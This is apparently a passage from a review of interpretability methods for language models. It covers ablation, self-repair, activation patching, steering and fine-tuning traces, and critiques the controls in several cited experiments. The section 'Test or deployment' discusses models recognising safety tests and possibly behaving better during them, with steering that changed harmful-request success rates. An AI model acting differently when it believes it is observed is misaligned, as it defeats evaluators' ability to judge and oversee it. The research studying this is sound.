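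*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports such self-repair in several model families. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied widely between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the loss.

Part of this self-repair comes from the final normalisation, which divides the activation by its size. Suppose the activation's component along the direction that separates the top two tokens is 6, of which one attention head contributes 2. If the activation's root mean square is 2, the logit margin is 6/2 = 3. Removing the head reduces the component to 4, so the margin would fall to 2 if the root mean square stayed the same. But removing the head also shrinks the activation. If its root mean square falls to 1.6, the margin is 4/1.6 = 2.5, which is half the expected drop, even though no later head or neuron has changed its output. Self-repair also comes from neurons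 that normally cancel some of the head's output and do so less when the head is gone.

Adjacent layers in many models also partly cancel each other's contributions when nothing has been removed. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues counted an average of 12.4 such corrections across the layers at a newline and 7.6 at the word "sustainability". They suggest this helps explain why steering often requires very large vectors, since the next layer may remove part of what the experimenter adds. If so, a small steering vector can fail even when the network uses the information, while a large one can push the activation off-distribution.

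An experimenter can detect self-repair by recording how each later component's contribution changes after an ablation, which takes little extra computation. Holding those contributions at their values from the unchanged run prevents the compensation, but it combines activations that would never occur together and so risks a false positive.

### Information in several places

Removing one copy of some information may have no lasting effect if another copy remains. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing to move. When the experimenters briefly silenced a motor area in one hemisphere, its normal pattern of activity soon returned, but when they silenced the area in both hemispheres, the pattern did not return by the end of the waiting period. Either side could apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

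The equivalent test in a network is to remove several components together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 heads and 523,776 pairs of heads. Removing more components at once also moves the activations further from their natural range.

Some information is spread across components in such a way that changing any one of them has no measurable effect. Wu and colleagues searched each attention head in layer 8 of GPT-2 for a direction carrying the name-position signal. Swapping the best direction in any one head changed 0 per cent of answers, and swapping a direction across the two most important heads changed fewer than 20 per cent. Swapping a single direction in the layer's combined attention output changed about 48 per cent. Anyone who tested only single heads would have wrongly concluded that this layer's attention didn't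 carry the signal.

An ablation can also remove the wrong subspace. Refitting a probe afterwards would reveal this, though it requires another probe for every layer tested. But removing whatever is still readable can damage the rest of the representation, as it did with grammatical relations in BERT.

### Effects too small for the measure

Counting changed answers can miss a real effect when the original margin is large. In the task with two names, Makelov and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name by an average of 3.5 logits, or odds of about 33 to 1. If removing a component cut the logit margin by a third, the odds would still be about 10 to 1, and the answer would not change.

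Measuring the logit difference would reveal the effect with no extra work, but expressing its change as a percentage can exaggerate small effects. Wu and colleagues point out that when the probability of the right name falls from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent, the logit difference halves, although the model's output has barely changed. Also reporting the original logit difference and the number of changed answers would make such exaggeration easier to spot.

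An intervention test can also miss a real effect if it uses too few prompts. If an intervention changes none of 20 answers, its true rate of changing answers could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 per cent at the same confidence level takes about 300 prompts with no changed answers.

### Null results that do not show disuse

Han and colleagues, whose probes could predict the next candidate a model would mention in a puzzle but not its final answer, also tried steering. At layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B, they pushed the activation by 40 per cent of its length in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for a chosen candidate. As a positive control, chosen in advance, they applied the same kind of push at the point where the model writes its answer, which should have changed that answer. It changed none of 400 answers. When applied just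 before the model mentioned a wrong candidate, the push changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases. They labelled the test "uninterpretable" and drew no conclusion from it.

They then replaced the whole activation just before the model mentioned one candidate with the activation from just before it mentioned another. The model named the second candidate next in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 8.6 per cent when the replacement came from a random position in the same text. Random noise of equal length had almost no effect. The final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases, against 0.3 per cent without any replacement.

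Han and colleagues do not conclude that the final answer is independent of the replaced activation, because they had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none. The model could also attend to its earlier reasoning before answering, so replacing the activation may have changed only one of several sources of the answer. Blocking attention to the earlier text would test this, but it might also prevent the model from solving the puzzle.

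In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026), language models predicted sequences generated by hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes over time and produces visible symbols. The best prediction of the next symbol depends on a belief, a set of probabilities for the current hidden state. A probe could read this belief accurately from the activations of OLMo-2-1B. Dai and colleagues then replaced the activation at the final position with one from a different sequence and checked whether the model's top prediction changed to the one implied by the new belief. The intervention failed even when they replaced the whole activation, which they interpret to mean that the belief is readable but unused.

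An intervention test can also fail because the donor run itself does not make the expected prediction. This must be the cause if the test fails even when the whole activation is replaced after the last layer. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix remain at that point, so the patched model must reproduce the donor run's output exactly. Dai and colleagues scored the patched model against the prediction implied by the belief, not against the model's own prediction in the donor run, and they note that OLMo-2-1B does poorly on this task. The model may therefore be bad at turning its belief into a prediction, or may do so differently from the ideal method. Scoring the unpatched donor runs in the same way would show how much of the failure comes from their own predictions, without new interventions.

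Replacing the whole activation also failed in the first few layers of Qwen-3-1.7B when the belief depended on a long history. The patch left the earlier symbols unchanged, so later layers could have used them to rebuild the original belief. Patching worked in later layers.

Working out what a patch must do can also expose a faulty experiment. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) added either a correct or an incorrect one-token answer to the same question, then replaced the activation in the incorrect run with the one from the correct run, one layer at a time. On a scale where 1 means full recovery of the correct token's logit, average recovery was near 0 in LLaMA-2 13B. In StableLM-2 1.6B it was about 1 at every layer, and 1.38 for one type of question. Marín excluded StableLM-2, arguing that a valid patch could not recover the answer at the first layer.

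But the two runs differ only in their last token, so all earlier positions hold identical activations. Replacing the activation at the last position makes the rest of the incorrect run identical to the correct run, whichever layer is patched. Recovery must therefore be exactly 1 at every layer. If the patch was the one the paper describes, the results near 0 and the 1.38 point to an error in the experiment and are not evidence about where the model processes facts. Testing the code on a case like this, where the correct result is known, takes only a few extra runs.

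## Tests on the differences that prompts and fine-tuning produce

In a small network trained on a known task, experimenters can decide in advance which variable to look for. But the difference in activations between two runs of a language model mixes many variables, such as the question asked, its wording, the expected form of the answer and the content of the text. Researchers have tested these differences whole and in parts. The results are hardest to judge when the intervention moves the activations further than its control does.

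### How far two questions push activations apart

Cheng and Kriegeskorte compared activations under pairs of questions about a story, such as one about its topic and one about its emotion, in six open-weight models. Three of the models read only text and three also take images. For each pair, they summed the squared differences between the activations at the final input token and divided by the summed squared length of the activations under the first question. This ratio rises almost steadily with depth, from between 0.0001 and 0.01 in early layers to between 0.1 and 1 at the top. Its square root, which gives the relative length of the difference, rises from 1–10 per cent to 32–100 per cent. The final token is the same under both questions, so part of this growth comes from new differences that attention brings in from earlier positions.

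The differences were largest when one of the questions was unrelated to the text or image, such as "What is the capital of France?" They were smallest between two questions like "Does this text express joy?" and "Does this text express sadness?" Yet for a joyful story, that small difference should change the answer from yes to no.

### Five maps from one question to another

Cheng and Kriegeskorte then looked for a rule that turns the activations under question A into those under question B. They fitted five kinds of map, each more flexible than the last, to four fifths of the stories or images and tested them on the rest. In the formulas below, x is an activation under question A, and a and b are the average activations under A and B. The figures are invented, for a total squared difference of 100:

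| Map | Formula | Squared difference left | Share explained by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | b + (x − a) | 40 | 60% |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | 35 | 5% |
| Axis scaling | b + (x − a)QD | 33 | 2% |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | 20 | 13% |
| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | 18 | 2% |

The shift moves every activation by the same vector. The next map can also rotate or reflect the whole cloud of activations (Q) and resize it (c). Axis scaling stretches each axis by its own factor (D), and the affine map can mix all the dimensions through a matrix M. The map g is a small neural network.

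In the real models, the shift explained the largest share, especially in early layers. The affine map added the next largest share, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Axis scaling and the nonlinear map each added little. Cheng and Kriegeskorte call the nonlinear share a lower bound. Their network g has only 512 hidden units, so its output can vary along at most 512 dimensions, and it cannot reproduce every affine map of an activation with 4,096 entries.

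Some of the difference reflects only the wording of a question. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted the maps to paraphrases of the emotion question and tested them on the original, the maps worked about as well as those fitted to the original in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, except in the earliest layers. In the image model LLaVA-OneVision-7B, with a question about artistic style, the maps fitted to paraphrases came close to matching the others only in deeper layers. So part of the difference in early layers is noise if the variable of interest is what the question asks.

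### Substituting the mapped activations

Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested the effect on the output by running a model on question A, replacing the final token's activation at one layer with its mapped version, and letting the model answer. For comparison, they also substituted the activation recorded under question B itself.

A geometric measure compared the distances between activations with the distances that the task implies, such as a short distance between two images that each show two people. The affine map was the first to come close to the geometry under question B. But shifts and rotations leave all distances unchanged, and uniform scaling multiplies them all by the same number, so the two simplest maps could not have improved this score, and the measure is only useful for comparing the other three.

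The answers themselves can reveal an effect of any of the five maps. Cheng and Kriegeskorte used keywords to check whether each answer addressed question B and whether it was correct. The shift alone could change the answers substantially, and each further map brought the scores closer to the reference. Their sample outputs show the same progression. Question A was "Are there people in this image?" and question B was "How many people are in this image?" The number of sample answers that gave the same count as the reference was:

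| Map | Qwen3-VL-8B (of 5) | LLaVA-OneVision-7B (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 0 | 4 |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | 2 | 6 |
| Axis scaling | 3 | 6 |
| Affine | 5 | 7 |
| Nonlinear | 5 | 7 |

Twelve answers are too few to rank neighbouring maps. When LLaVA started from "What is the capital of France?" instead, rotation with uniform scaling and the affine map each matched the reference on five of seven images.

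When asked the unrelated question "What is 2+2?", LLaVA answered "4" regardless of the image. After the shift, it answered "two" for an image with five people and for two images with none. After rotation and scaling, it gave the right count for all three. The shift seems to have carried the request to count people, while the count itself depended on the part of the difference that varies between images. Cheng and Kriegeskorte likewise conclude that this smaller remainder has a disproportionate effect on behaviour.

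The experiment substitutes the real activation as a positive control, but it has no control map. An affine map fitted after shuffling the pairing of the stories could serve as one, since it would reproduce the average activation under question B without any information about the individual story. A random vector of equal length could serve as the control for the shift. Even without these controls, the difference very probably contains information that the model uses, because a random disturbance is unlikely to turn "4" into "five" for an image that shows five people.

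The evidence about how the model processes a question is weaker. The affine map relates the activations under question A to those under question B, but it isn't a step in the model's computation, because the model computes each activation from its own input. The substitution also left the activations at the image positions unchanged, so the remaining layers could have obtained the count from there.

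### Replacing the most and least changed layers

Companies often place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how 20 such prompts changed the activations of 17 models on 100 queries. They counted a layer as changed if the CKA similarity between its activations with and without the system prompt fell below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assign a persona changed 50 per cent of layers on average, and prompts that prescribe a format changed 45 per cent. Safety prompts changed 7 per cent, close to the 5 per cent for minimal prompts such as "You are an AI".

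One experiment tested whether the changed layers matter. Each model was run with a system prompt, and the activations at its five most changed layers were replaced with those from a run without the prompt. The same was done at the five least changed layers for comparison. The outcome measured was the share of output lines that looked like code, using ten programming queries per model. In 16 of 17 models, replacing the most changed layers altered this share by over 0.01 more than replacing the least changed layers did. In the three largest models, the effects were above 0.42 for the most changed layers and below 0.03 for the least changed.

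This comparison does not control for the size of the replaced difference. Usama and Chang chose the layers by how much they had changed, so one replacement generally changes the activations much more than the other. If two runs have identical activations at a layer, replacing one run's activations with the other's does nothing, however important the layer is. Their own measurements also link size to CKA. In each of the 14 smaller models, the length of the difference at the middle layer correlated at 0.71 to 0.95 with the share of layers that a prompt changed.

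The two sets of layers may also differ in depth. In several model families, the sharpest drop in CKA comes in the last 6 per cent of the network, where few layers remain that could read the system prompt again and restore its effect. A fairer test would move the activations by the same distance in both sets and compare layers at similar depths. The existing test shows that the differences at the most changed layers together affect the output, but not that equally large changes elsewhere would have less effect.

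With ten queries, the margin of 0.01 is also easy to exceed by chance. One extra line of code in a fifth of the answers is enough if each answer is 20 lines long. The gap in the three largest models is far too wide for chance to explain.

Usama and Chang also conclude that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply. A probe could identify the category of a system prompt at every layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8 per cent, even though CKA stayed near 1 for safety prompts. But a shift shared by all activations doesn't change CKA, and such a shift was the largest component of the differences between questions in Cheng and Kriegeskorte's models. A score near 1 therefore doesn't show that a safety prompt has little effect.

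The experiments were also poorly suited to detecting an effect of safety prompts. The 100 queries covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions, which give a model little reason to refuse, and the patching test measured only code. Usama and Chang also report that the prompt "You have no restrictions" changes CKA across layers in almost the same pattern as the restrictive prompts (correlation 0.997). The prompts may still affect the model differently, because shifts in opposite directions would produce identical patterns.

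### Test or deployment

A model that recognises a safety test might behave better during the test than in ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open-weight models whether transcripts of conversations came from tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript gets a higher score than a random transcript from ordinary use, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best model reached 0.714, below the 0.819 of human annotators.

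In almost every model, the best probe scored higher than the model's own answers, and the highest probe AUROC was 0.860. This suggests that the probes found information missing from the answers, but the probes and the answers came from different datasets, and each probe score is the maximum over layers. In the model with the score of 0.860, the average over layers was only 0.556.

A test on a single dataset gives better evidence. Nayan and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whether it was under its developers' oversight, then added text describing the conversation as a test. Accuracy fell from 57.5 per cent to as low as 33.8 per cent, but a logistic-regression probe trained on the original prompts could still separate prompts with oversight from those without, with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

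To find out whether models use this information, Nayan and colleagues steered them along the average difference between test and deployment prompts. Steering at one layer changed the AUROC of the answers by at most 0.017 in three models. In a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they steered at layers 4, 9 and 15 together. The table gives the results for the transcript task, with positive strengths pushing towards "test":

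| Vector | Strength | AUROC | Test transcripts called tests (%) | Deployment transcripts called tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.676 | 78.7 | 67.1 |
| Learned | +0.8 | 0.552 | 85.2 | 82.8 |
| Random | +0.8 | 0.685 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Learned | −0.8 | 0.601 | 51.8 | 46.3 |
| Random | −0.8 | 0.608 | 84.9 | 78.6 |

At −0.8, the random vector lowered the AUROC almost as much as the learned one, so the drop at that strength is not evidence that the learned direction is special. Nayan and colleagues write that the random controls reproduced none of the effects, which is true at +0.8 but not at −0.8. The source table prints the negative strength as 0.0, apparently by mistake.

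The last two columns give better evidence for the learned direction. Pushing towards "test" made the model call more transcripts tests, and pushing the other way made it call far fewer transcripts tests. The random vector also changed these percentages, but mostly by less. The table gives only one control value for each strength, so it's unclear how much the effect varies between random vectors. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the results, because accuracy on two standard benchmarks fell by only 1 to 3 points.

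Steering also affected safety. On 200 harmful requests, steering towards "test" raised the share that succeeded by 7.5 percentage points, while the random vector lowered it by 2.5 points. Steering towards "deployment" lowered it by 7.5 points. So the vector affects more than the answer to a direct question about tests.

It is less clear what the vector represents. When the researchers varied the format of the prompts independently of whether they came from a test, the AUROC of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own answers fell to 0.491, no better than guessing. The vector may therefore represent the format of benchmark questions rather than whether the model is being tested. The near-perfect probe on Gemma doesn't help to validate the vector either, because it was a logistic regression. A probe built from average differences, as the steering vectors were, stayed near chance on the same prompts.

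Nayan and colleagues conclude that steering has to act on several layers at once to have an effect. However, they did not try both single-layer and multi-layer steering on any one model, and the multi-layer steering was also stronger in total (three pushes of 0.8, compared with one of 1.2). Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at one layer with a larger vector would test whether the number of layers or the total push matters.

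### A shift left by narrow fine-tuning

Two runs can also share a prompt and differ only in the model's weights. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow subject. They ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the differences in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

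Adding these average differences to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write about its training subject. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice began, "Triple the risk to make returns? High-growth stocks help you earn big." A model trained on false facts about baking produced a cake recipe instead. A third model, which had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

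The differences contained enough information to identify the subject of the training. An AI agent was shown the steered texts and the words most closely associated with the differences. After sending five prompts to each of 33 models, it identified at least the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of them. An agent without this information did so for 39 per cent, using 50 prompts for each model.

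The main steering results compare steered text with unsteered text. But the researchers steered the fine-tuned model, and a model trained intensively on cakes might write about cakes after any sufficiently strong disturbance. Steering with random vectors of equal length would test this explanation, as would adding the difference to the original model.

A second experiment tested whether the fine-tuned model relies on the difference. At every position, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's component along the average difference with the original model's. On the fine-tuning texts, the replacement made predictions worse in all three models. On ordinary web text, it made them better in the Qwen and Llama models. In Gemma 3 1B it made them slightly worse, but about as much as the controls did.

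The controls repeated the replacement along 64 differences between real activations at random positions in chat data. They used these instead of random vectors because later layers may barely respond to random vectors, which would make the control too easy to beat. The controls match the tested direction in dimension, but replacing along them probably changes the activations less, because the two models differ systematically along their average difference and may hardly differ along a direction taken from chat data.

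Size alone cannot explain the opposite signs in the Qwen and Llama models, though, because a mere disturbance should harm predictions on both kinds of text. The average difference apparently helps these models predict cake articles and hinders them on web text. This difference is the same vector for every web text, so it carries no information about the text and is noise there, but it still affects the output.

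Much of this shift seems unnecessary for what the models learned. When Minder and colleagues added one unrelated web text for every ten fine-tuning documents, the traces became much weaker. With two web texts per document, steering had almost no effect on the subject of the output. Llama 3.2 1B learned the false facts less well from the mixed data, but the other two models were affected considerably less. Minder and colleagues suggest that the shift arises because every document in a narrow dataset covers the same subject, so a model can improve its predictions by always leaning towards it.

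### When fine-tuning changes what the answer uses

Fine-tuning might also leave a model's information intact and change only how the answer draws on it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, argues that this is largely what happens when developers turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into an assistant. One test used statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock measured how well probes and the models' own answers separated true from false statements, using a version of d' with a maximum of 4.54. A negative value means that the model rated false statements as more likely to be true:

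| Model | Probe, base | Probe, assistant | Answers, base | Answers, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |

Every statement in the set says that a city is not in a country, so it is true exactly when the city and the country don't match. A probe can score perfectly by detecting the mismatch, even if the model has not yet taken the word "not" into account. The probe results therefore don't establish that the two base models knew which statements were true but failed to use this knowledge.

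Another of Laubrock's results suggests that this happened. A probe trained on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", got negated ones backwards in both base models, with a d' of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. After the first stage of assistant training, the same kind of probe had a d' of 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 3.05 in Apertus. The base models may therefore have represented whether the city and country match, but not whether the negated statement was true. A single probe trained on both plain and negated statements would test this better.

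Laubrock also patched activations between the base model and the version after the first training stage, giving both the same prompt. In OLMo 2, inserting the trained model's layer 12 activations at the words of the statement gave the base model 82 per cent of the improvement. By layer 16, almost all of the improvement came from patching the positions after the statement. Laubrock acknowledges that training had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents the statement itself. In Apertus, patching the words of the statement never gave more than 23 per cent of the improvement, while patching the positions after it gave 96 per cent at layer 10.

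These patches do not control for size either. In a related task, the activations of the two versions were very similar at the positions of the text and much less similar where the answer forms, so patches near the answer replace larger differences. But in OLMo 2, one patch after the statement raised d' from 0.63 to 3.26, close to the trained model's 3.20, which a large random disturbance would be very unlikely to do. Patches that make answers worse are less convincing. For example, inserting the trained model's activations into the Apertus base model on the related task lowered d' to −0.48, far below the trained model's −0.04.

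The related task was to judge whether a German text came from a human or an AI. Probes did this well, though on short chat messages a classifier that only counted words did better than the typical probe. The models' own answers were often near or below chance, and assistant training lowered their d' by an average of 0.34 across six model families.

Laubrock then tested directly whether training can determine which information the answers use. Each version of OLMo 2's base model received the same 20,000 training conversations. Some also received about 2,000 judgements of news articles, with correct labels, random labels or labels for an unrelated question. The d' of the answers to the authorship question was:

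| Added judgements | New articles from the same sources | Local newspaper | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Unrelated question | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on random labels controls for learning the form of the question and answer, and training on the unrelated question controls for practice at judging texts. Neither produced the improvement. Probe results at the text positions changed little, so the correct labels mainly taught the model to use information that was already readable.

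The model trained on correct labels did worse than chance on chat messages, because the features that mark AI writing in news articles partly mark human writing in chats. In other models, a probe trained on newspaper text also tended to mistake human chats for AI ones and vice versa (median d' about −0.5). The trained model was using information readable from its activations, but this information reflected how AI writes news rather than authorship in general.

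The experiment did not reproduce the decline on newspaper and textbook texts that followed OLMo 2's official training. The 20,000 conversations were about 2 per cent of the official data, and training on them alone left the answers close to the base model's. The cause of the original decline is still unknown.
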